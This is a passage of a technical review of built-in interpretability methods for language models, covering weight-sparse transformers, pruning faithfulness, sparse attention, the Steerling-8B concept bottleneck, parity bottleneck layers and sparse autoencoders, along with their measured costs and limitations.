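Leo Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. When zeros fall in no regular pattern, the chip either wastes many operations multiplying by zero or uses its slower circuits.

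Better software would make sparse networks more efficient. So would better training, because many neurons in the current models end up doing nothing. But the team argues that even a chip designed for sparse networks couldn't make them as efficient as dense ones, because the wiring needed to send each weight to its own destination would take up space that a dense design uses for arithmetic.

Size is the other obstacle. The team couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number in DeepSeek-V3. Training for longer lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it didn't solve the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both the size limit and the cost as unsolved.

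The team doesn't expect to train a leading model this way. They hope to build a series of interpretable models, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and learn from them what to look for in larger dense ones. That will only work if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. Both kinds do predict the same tokens well or badly, about as consistently as two dense models that differ only in their random starting weights. This is weak evidence, because different computations can produce the same mistakes.

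Comparing the circuits directly is difficult. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The circuits in a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They appeared to share many attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

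### Bridges to dense models

The OpenAI team proposes to get around the cost by training a sparse model as a companion to an existing dense one. Before every attention step and every feed-forward step, one "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also includes hybrid runs, in which one model processes the first few layers and the other processes the rest, and rewards final predictions that match the dense model's.

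A researcher can then find a readable channel in the sparse model, change it, and carry the change across the bridge. The team tried this twice with a four-layer dense model. In the first test, the prompt opened a string with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote, and the dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines such as `while True`, which need a colon, from `return True`, which doesn't. The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

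These tests show that the translated change affects the dense model in the expected direction, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. A bridge also makes the sparse model the kind of stand-in that Rudin objects to, since the two models may differ wherever the translation is wrong. The team notes that each bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder, so it belongs with the post-hoc methods even though the sparse model itself is interpretable by design.

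Bridges are attractive mainly because the sparse companion could cover only part of what a leading model does. Explaining all of it would take too much compute. Leo Gao and colleagues suggest training a companion only on text that involves, for example, deception or refusals, but they had not tried this when they proposed it.

### What the pruning method can invent

Both the circuits and the 16-fold comparison came from pruning. In a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori showed that pruning can also find small, readable circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori trained sparse and dense models on short, simple stories and tested them on three tasks in English. The basic finding mostly held up. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the third, telling questions from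 statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. In the sensible version, the model reads a phrase like "when Leo ran home," and should continue with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A model trained on stories has no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is some reassurance, but 30 is very few for a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

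This can happen because choosing which nodes to freeze is itself a form of training. A large network has so many nodes that some combination will probably produce almost any answer once the nodes that counteract it are frozen. Drori identified one way this happens. Just before its final step, the network rescales the stream to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what the layers add to the stream, which makes it smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. A few nodes that contributed only slightly to the right answer in the full model can then determine the output. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

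Even on sensible tasks, the pruned circuits worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the name. In the pruned version, it attended equally to every position, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were inactive everywhere except at names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One detected questions in the pruned circuit, but its activation in the full model didn't indicate whether a sentence was a question.

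The most serious problem was that many pruned circuits failed on new inputs. In another task, a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by producing the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on this method. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on same-gender prompts. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

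These findings undermine pruning as a way to show what a model computes, but as Drori points out, they don't count against sparse training. The 16-fold figure reflects a real difference between sparse and dense models under one algorithm, but nobody can be sure how large that difference is until someone repeats the comparison with a more faithful method. The bracket circuit is better supported because it predicted errors in the unpruned model.

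Drori's circuits may also be less faithful than OpenAI's. Drori froze nodes at zero instead of at their average because this made the circuits smaller, but later thought that averages might have been better. Leo Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their own circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires a circuit to keep working when each supposedly irrelevant node takes a value from some other input. This disrupts the model much more than using an average does. A test could also freeze many different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, including subsets chosen to do the most damage, to catch circuits that work only because of one lucky combination of frozen nodes.

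### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can compare sparse and dense models without pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, took single nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers and asked whether a short rule could describe when each one matters.

They set a weight to zero, ran the model over a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed about 100 rules, each written as a short Python function. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best rule was that the current word is `import` or `from`. To score a rule, the researchers switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

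$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss with the weight switched off everywhere, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss with the weight on only where the rule applies. A good rule has a recovery of at least 0.75. Recovery must be no more than 0.25 when the weight is on only where the rule does *not* apply, and the rule may cover at most half the text. These conditions exclude rules that pass only because they are vague.

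The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. To pass the robust test, a weight's rule had to score reliably well over ten further samples of text that the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
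| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The middle two rows give the fairest comparison, because those models share an architecture and a training set. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a robust explanation. In the first column, about one dense weight in eight seemed to have an explanation until the researchers tried the rules on new text, so a less careful study might easily have missed this difference.

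Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also looked at a neuron in OpenAI's model that responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Their rules for this neuron distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers, a detail that the label "detects digits" omits.

Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the most interpretable model failed the robust test. Some of them may have a clear function that the rules couldn't express. The rules mostly consider the current word and its neighbours, so they miss conditions such as being inside an unfinished string. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The paper concludes that most parameters in a sparse model have an explanation, but this count is generous because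 it includes the zero weights, which have nothing to explain.

### Sparse activations and sparse attention

Designers can also keep the weights dense and make the activations sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. To measure how readable a neuron was, they had a language model describe it and then use the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same pretraining loss and 50% for chance. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach that loss. Circuits for individual predictions contained a median of 12 neurons, but the team found them by setting all other neurons to zero, so Drori's criticism may apply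 to these circuits too.

For models that already exist, the most promising results concern attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every link between two token positions in every attention head. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little information through. They then continued training the model to close as many gates as it could without its loss rising above a limit $\tau$:

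$$\min_\theta \sum_\ell \mathbb{E}\big[|A_\ell|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $|A_\ell|$ for the number of open gates in layer $\ell$. The training procedure gives more weight to closing gates while the loss is below the limit and less when the loss exceeds it.

GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, used 0.44%. The average head in GPT-2 therefore reads from far fewer than one position per token, so most heads do nothing most of the time. The limits allowed GPT-2's loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 and OLMo's from 2.25 to 2.29, and OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks, so the paper's claim that the models keep their original performance is nearly right.

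Circuits became simpler as well. When GPT-2 had to copy a string of letters, explaining 90% of its preference for the right letter took 61 attention heads before the extra training and 9 afterwards. Across all tasks and both models, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer, "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

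This method takes much less compute than training a sparse model from scratch, and it works on a model with more than a hundred times as many weights as the OpenAI team's limit for nonzero weights. But it simplifies only how information moves between positions, and the feed-forward layers stay dense. The reported circuit sizes are also somewhat understated, because Draye and colleagues tried freezing components both at zero and at their average and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

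The extra training seems essential. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that deleting weights from a trained image-recognition transformer made its circuits larger. A model that loses connections without further training to reorganize the rest may have to spread the same work over more of its parts.

Another approach rewrites the weights of a finished model in a sparser form. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two matrices that are mostly zero:

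$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. When the team replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2, the small errors added up and the loss rose to 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries brought it down to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights needed more than 100 times as much text to reach 3.45. That comparison leaves out the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but anyone who starts from a finished model doesn't have to repeat that training.

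The rewritten model also had more convincing circuits on two of the four tasks. On those two, switching off the circuit found in the sparse-trained model barely hurt performance, so that circuit can't have been necessary. The models were about equal on the other two tasks. These results don't show that OpenAI's method is worse in general, because only about 68% of the weights in Yan and colleagues' comparison were zero, compared with 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models.

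## Experiments with models that must predict through named concepts

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of concepts before training, such as "calendar dates" or "contract law". They train one layer to detect these concepts and make the model predict from what that layer detects. Even in a sparse model, by contrast, researchers have to work out after training what each neuron means. In their survey, Gao and colleagues count concept bottlenecks as one of five ways to build interpretability into a language model.

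The most ambitious example is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that Guide Labs developed and describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company builds interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they work, and it designed most of the tests of Steerling-8B. The model's predictions split exactly into contributions from concepts, but three-quarters of those concepts have no names, and the split covers only the last step of the computation.

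### How the bottleneck got a side channel

Pang Wei Koh and coauthors introduced the concept bottleneck in 2020, for classifying images. One of their networks graded arthritis of the knee from x-rays. Its first part, $\phi$, turned the x-ray $x$ into a short list of concept values $c$, such as the size of any bone spurs. Its second part, $\psi$, computed the grade $y$ from those values alone:

$$c = \phi(x), \qquad y = \psi(c)$$

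Training penalizes errors in both the concepts and the grade, so someone has to label both. But a doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that value and get a new grade.

The weakness is that two x-rays with the same concept values must get the same grade, even if they differ in a way the list leaves out. Koh's team had detailed medical labels, and their networks came close to the accuracy of ordinary ones. With a less complete list, the bottleneck loses useful information and accuracy falls. The problem is much worse for text, because no list covers everything that affects the next word.

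In 2024 Aya Ismail, now a co-founder of Guide Labs, and coauthors dealt with this by adding a second set of values, $u$, that nobody labels:

$$y = \psi(c, u)$$

$u$ can carry information that the named concepts miss, which restores the accuracy. But if $u$ carries enough information to predict $y$ by itself, the model can ignore $c$. The concept values may then be perfectly accurate but have no effect on the answer, so correcting one wouldn't change it. Ismail's team penalized overlap between the two sets, which discourages the model from storing the same information twice but doesn't force it to use the named concepts.

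Even without the side channel, a model can pass along information that its concept labels don't describe. A concept value is usually a number between 0 and 1, so 0.91 and 0.93 can both mean "present" while passing different information to the next layer. Researchers call this leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a value labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

### Earlier designs for language models

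Something similar happened in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic tried to make a language model's neurons more readable. They replaced the simple function inside each neuron with one called SoLU, which lets the most active neurons in a layer suppress the others. The share of neurons that people could quickly explain rose from 35% to 60%. But the model performed well only with an extra rescaling step after the neurons, and this step magnified the small activations that SoLU had suppressed. Those small activations seemed to carry features missing from the readable neurons.

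Backpack models, which John Hewitt and coauthors introduced in 2023, give every word several "sense vectors". The model predicts from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far, so a person can see and edit what each sense contributes. A Backpack with 170 million parameters predicted text about as well as a GPT-2 with 124 million. But an ordinary transformer computes the weights in the sum, and nothing in the design explains why they take the values they do.

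In 2025, Chung-En Sun and coauthors applied the concept bottleneck to large language models in CB-LLM. They used ChatGPT to write the concepts for particular datasets, such as film reviews or news stories. Guide Labs considers such lists good but far too narrow for a model that must also handle code, mathematics and scientific papers.

### The Atlas library

A general-purpose bottleneck needs labels for an enormous range of topics, attached to the whole of the training text. Guide Labs produced them with a system called Atlas, which relies on other AI models at nearly every step:

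1. A language model read 44 million short passages and gave each one 10 to 15 tags on average. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, and a language model judged whether the tags in each cluster belonged together. About 17,000 clusters failed.
3. A language model named the remaining clusters, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates.
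4. A smaller model learned to assign the finished labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages.

The resulting list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 relate to alignment.

A language model can write a sensible-sounding name for an incoherent cluster, so Guide Labs also had people evaluate the concepts and their names. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They recognized a concept in 55% of their responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing who had written each name. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50.

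The names therefore seem good where there is a concept to name, but the labels on individual passages are less reliable. When a language model rated their relevance on new text, the average rating was 2.94 out of 5, and Guide Labs counted anything rated 2 or higher as a success. Steerling-8B learned its concepts from these labels, including the incorrect ones.

### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

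Steerling-8B is mostly a 32-layer transformer. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in masked tokens, up to 64 at a time, instead of writing strictly from left to right. The concept module sits between the last layer and the output head, the final multiplication that turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token.

The module takes the list of numbers $h$ that the transformer has computed for a position and estimates how strongly each concept is present. Every concept also has its own fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as $h$. The module multiplies each direction by the concept's activation and adds up the results, which gives

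$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the total for the 33,732 known concepts. The total for another 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which the model found for itself during training and which have no labels, is $\hat{u}$. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever is left over. Because the output head only multiplies and adds, the logit $\ell_y$ of any token $y$ splits in the same way:

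$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

where $W_y$ is the output head's list of weights for that token. The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept.

Suppose the model is about to name the month of Adam Kalai's birthday. With invented numbers and only three active concepts, the sum might look like this:

| Part | Activation | Contribution to "July" | Contribution to "June" |
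|---|---|---|---|
| Known: calendar dates | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 |
| Known: biography | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Unknown concept | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Residual | | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Logit | | 3.2 | 2.4 |

The known concepts contribute 2.0 of the 3.2 logit for "July", so they explain well why the model is about to name a month, but not why "July" scores higher than "June". The two logits differ by 0.8, which makes "July" about 2.2 times as likely as "June", and all of that difference comes from the unknown concept and the residual. Switching off "calendar dates" would lower both logits by 1.8 and leave the difference unchanged.

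A real model has many more concepts, and some of them may distinguish between months. But most of its concepts are topics, which explain what a passage is about better than they explain why it contains one fact instead of another. For example, when Steerling-8B answered a question about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the concepts that contributed most to one passage of its answer were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

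Four penalties train the model. The first is for predicting text badly. The second is for missing the Atlas labels, which apply to whole passages, while the model estimates concepts token by token. The training procedure therefore combines the estimates $k_t$ for a concept at each token $t$ into the probability that it appears at least once:

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

For example, estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three tokens give 0.64. The third penalty pushes the unknown concepts to account for everything the known ones leave out, and the fourth discourages the two groups from overlapping. Training also drops part of the residual at random so that the model can't depend on it.

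### What the concept module costs

In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small penalty that doesn't grow with the model. Ismail and Adebayo founded the company. The later paper tests the claim by training left-to-right and diffusion models at several sizes, each with and without the concept module.

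In these runs, the increase in loss from adding the module doesn't grow with compute. According to the fitted curves, ten times as much compute lowers the loss of a left-to-right model by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models the figures are 11% and 15%. Guide Labs doesn't conclude that concepts help larger models learn faster. The concept list is the same length for every model, so the module makes up about 89% of the weights at the smallest size and only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. It would shrink less if the list grew too, and the company hopes to reach millions of concepts.

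The evidence also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the paper emphasizes. The runs that compare models with and without the module span a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of them, and Guide Labs didn't train a version without concepts to compare it with. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close for such a large extrapolation, but it only shows that the loss of the whole design was roughly predictable, and it can't separate the effect of the concepts from everything else.

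The comparison with other companies' models has the same problem. The table gives percentage scores for Steerling-8B and six open models of similar size. Guide Labs says those six models used about 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
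| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points below the average of the other six models, which is the basis for the company's claim to come within roughly 10%. It scores nearly 16 points below the best of them. It beats the two weakest mainly because of its mathematics score, which rose from 14% to 44% in a final stage of training with more mathematics and code. It does worse than both on three tests of everyday reasoning. The newest of the other six dates from early 2025. The table shows that a concept model can be useful, but it can't be used to measure how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models also differ in their training data.

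### How much the named concepts carry

Guide Labs tracks interpretability with four measures: how well the module detects the Atlas concepts, how little the known and unknown parts overlap, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, known or unknown, and how well the tokens that a concept makes more likely fit its name. All four improved with more compute, although individual models varied a lot around the fitted curves. On the last measure, a language model rated Steerling-8B 3.77 out of 5 on average.

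It is encouraging that a larger model makes better use of its concepts, because one might expect it to have more ways to predict without them. But these measures can't be applied to an ordinary model, which has no concept module, so they can't show whether Steerling-8B is easier to understand than a dense network of the same size.

The third measure matters most for the claim that the model predicts through concepts. It divides the size of the concept contributions by the size of all three parts:

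$$\frac{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y|}{|\hat{k}^\top W_y| + |\hat{u}^\top W_y| + |\varepsilon^\top W_y|}$$

Steerling-8B's average is 87.6%. This figure combines known and unknown concepts, and the company gives no separate figure for the known ones. In the birthday example, the measure would be 2.9 divided by 3.2, or 91%, even though the named concepts do not influence the choice of month.

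The measure can also overstate the concepts' share of a logit when contributions cancel. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The residual then supplies half of the final logit of 2, but the measure still puts the concepts' share at 90%.

The design that Ismail and colleagues described in 2025 had no residual, so every prediction had to go through known or unknown concepts. Guide Labs later trained a model with about a billion weights both with and without a residual. Without it, the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, so the company kept the residual.

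The model seems to need the residual much less once training is over. Guide Labs reports in its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the named and unnamed concepts together carry most of the information. A more useful test would measure how much the model loses without the 101,196 unnamed concepts.

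### Does the model meet its own conditions?

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness:** the concepts are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. **Agreement:** the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept.
3. **Validity:** training has prepared the model for such changes.
4. **Interpretation:** each concept's description is accurate.
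5. **Coverage:** the concepts account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder.

Agreement is the condition the design meets most clearly. Someone who changes a concept's activation in the final sum and leaves the other parts alone can calculate the exact effect on every logit. Few post-hoc methods are as precise.

There is reason to doubt nativeness. The residual contains whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to $h$. In normal use, the output is therefore exactly what it would be if the transformer sent $h$ straight to the output head. If the module gave a concept the wrong activation, the residual would make up the difference and the answer would stay the same. The module does influence the model during training, when part of the residual is missing, and it lets people edit the output. But in an ordinary answer,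 the concept activations describe $h$ after the transformer has computed it.

The fourth and fifth conditions are hard to meet together. The 87.6% counts towards coverage, but much of it may come from unknown concepts, which have no descriptions to check. Only the named concepts' share could satisfy both conditions, and the paper does not report it.

A forum post with the same title as the company's announcement, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without giving the concepts any real effect on its decisions. Training a model against a probe for hallucinations carries a similar risk. The post's objection is too strong for the last step, where changing a concept does change the output, but it is a fair criticism of any claim about earlier steps. A module can learn to recognize "calendar dates" in $h$ whether the transformer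 remembered Kalai's birthday, guessed it or copied it from the prompt, and an explanation that names the concept looks the same in all three cases.

Guide Labs anticipates this objection. It defines inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular kinds of explanation and "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". That position is reasonable, but the announcement was less careful than the paper. It said that the model could "explain every token it produces" by tracing it to the prompt, to concepts and to the training data that "drove the output". The paper claims only that the model finds training passages similar to its output, not that they influenced that output.

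The explanations that refer to the prompt use Integrated Gradients, with the masked token as the baseline. This is a more natural baseline than a list of zeros because Steerling-8B was trained on many masked tokens. But the limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for Integrated Gradients still apply.

### Can people control the model through its concepts?

If a model's predictions depend on its concepts, steering it by adding a concept's direction to its activations should make it write about that concept. The first version of Steerling-8B often didn't do so. Guide Labs tested 72 concepts and had a language model score the outputs on how strongly they expressed the concept and how well they read, each from 0 to 2. Steering reached a combined score of 1.02, compared with 1.16 for putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active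 in the module, however strongly the researchers steered.

Guide Labs concluded that the model's training had never included such changes, so the third condition had failed. It added four short training phases that rewarded the model for responding to them, and the score rose to 1.15. The company deserves credit for publishing the failure, which shows that a concept layer alone doesn't make a model controllable.

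An outside team had less success with the released model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Steerling-8B on 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. The model recognized 51 of these. They then varied the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard to see whether the model would catch more. They report detailed results for cases that a doctor had written, where the model had initially missed 85 hazards and caught 47.

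The best setting corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had caught before. Changing concepts at random corrected 26 misses and caused 29 new ones. Basu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and concluded that the concepts had no targeted effect.

The result is disappointing for anyone who hoped to repair errors by adjusting concepts, but it is weaker evidence about the concepts than it seems, because Steerling-8B could hardly do the task. It flagged 35% of the urgent cases and 30% of the harmless ones. A model that answered every case again at random, with a 36% chance of flagging it, would correct about 36% of its misses and lose about 64% of its successes. The random changes came close to that, with 31% and 62%. The model may have contained no knowledge of triage for the concepts to bring out.

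Guide Labs deliberately limited the number of concepts active at a time to 32, out of 33,732. Basu and colleagues found that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, which leaves about 27 active concepts, yet they suggest on this basis that the concept layer contributes too little to matter. They also describe the concepts as medical, although Atlas covers every subject in the training text and only about 8% of its concepts concern medicine. A fairer test would use a task the model can do and concepts clearly relevant to it.

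Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, cites this experiment as evidence that one concept layer is not enough. Yang's main argument, which doesn't depend on the experiment, is that a single layer shows only one stage of a computation with many steps, so it can't reveal which step went wrong. Yang proposes models with several readable checkpoints but hasn't built a general-purpose one.

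### Bottlenecks at every layer

The ParityTransformer, which appeared in July 2026, has a bottleneck in every layer, but its features have no names. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained versions with about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights, roughly the size range of GPT-2. Before each feed-forward step, the model must rewrite its activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, and the feed-forward step receives only this combination.

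A sparse autoencoder does much the same to a finished model. Building one into every layer from the start is usually impractical, because the chip has to keep fetching the features' directions from memory. Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating each direction from the feature's number. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary. Each coordinate of its direction depends on some of these digits. The coordinate is positive if those digits contain an even number of ones and negative otherwise. A coordinate that depends on the first two digits is therefore positive, and one that depends on the last two is negative.

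The rule for choosing the digits comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, at the suggestion of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It guarantees that any two directions in a stream of $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product no larger than

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

in absolute value. For the larger model, which has 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.04. To save more time, the model doesn't check every feature. It scores a first group and then only the features linked to the ones that scored highest.

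The directions are fixed before training, so the model has to learn what to use each one for. Mack and colleagues compared the resulting features with those that sparse autoencoders found in ordinary models of similar ability. The built-in features were slightly better for detecting known properties of text. They almost never showed absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. They also gave better control, since changing the model's answer took fewer edits to the built-in features in three well-studied tasks, including choosing the right pronoun.

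Language models did better with the autoencoders' features than with the built-in ones, both at describing them in words and at predicting from a description when a feature would be active. The built-in features are certainly part of the model's computation, but that doesn't make them easy to understand.

Mack and colleagues point out that no hidden channel can carry other information into the feed-forward step, but this guarantee covers only the step's input. Attention still reads the stream directly, and the weights inside the feed-forward step are dense. The team also tried bottlenecks before attention and found the results harder to interpret.

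Mack and colleagues estimate that training a ParityTransformer takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model of similar ability. The larger model needed 6.7 times as much text and took 1.2 times as long per token, which multiplies to about 8. The smaller one needed 9.4 times as much text and took 1.5 times as long per token, which multiplies to about 14. These increases are far below the 100- to 1,000-fold increase for weight-sparse models, but well above what Guide Labs reports for a single concept module at the end.

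Two sizes are too few to show whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. The ordinary model in the larger comparison was also trained on only 3 billion tokens, about two per weight, while a common rule of thumb is around 20. The ratio could be quite different for models with a normal amount of training.

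## How much sparse features and circuit tracing recover from ordinary models

The leading language models have no built-in bottleneck like the ParityTransformer's, so researchers have to extract readable units from them after training. Since 2023 the main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which finds many features that people can name. In 2025 Anthropic used a closely related method to trace how one of its production models answered particular questions. But these methods miss a substantial part of what the models compute, and on practical detection tasks they have mostly performed worse than simpler ones.

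### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run the finished model over millions of tokens and record its activations at one place, such as the residual stream after the middle layer. The model's own weights stay fixed. They then train a second network to rewrite each recorded list of numbers $x$. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it computes

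$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant for each feature, and applies a simple function $\sigma$, such as ReLU. The result $f$ contains one activation per feature, and there are many more features than numbers in $x$. The decoder turns $f$ back into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant.

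In the original recipe, training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. If training minimized only this term, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and no single one would mean much. The second term penalizes every active feature in proportion to its activation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the largest activations, for example the top 64.

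Neither term in the loss measures what a feature means. People or language models name the features after training, by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly. A misleading feature sometimes gives a lower loss than an accurate one. Suppose a model stores "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" as perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short", an accurate autoencoder activates both features at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could instead point the second feature along the diagonal between the two directions. That feature alone, with an activation of about 1.41, reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$, but the "begins with S" feature is then inactive on "short", even though the word begins with S.

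The absorption that Mack and colleagues tested for happens in practice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B whose "begins with S" feature did not activate on "short". A feature for the word itself activated instead. Switching off this word feature cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while switching off any other feature changed it by less than 0.5.

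### From features to an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model, but not how the model computes the next ones. A transcoder has the same two parts, but it is trained to predict the output of a feed-forward step from its input, so its features can replace that step's neurons.

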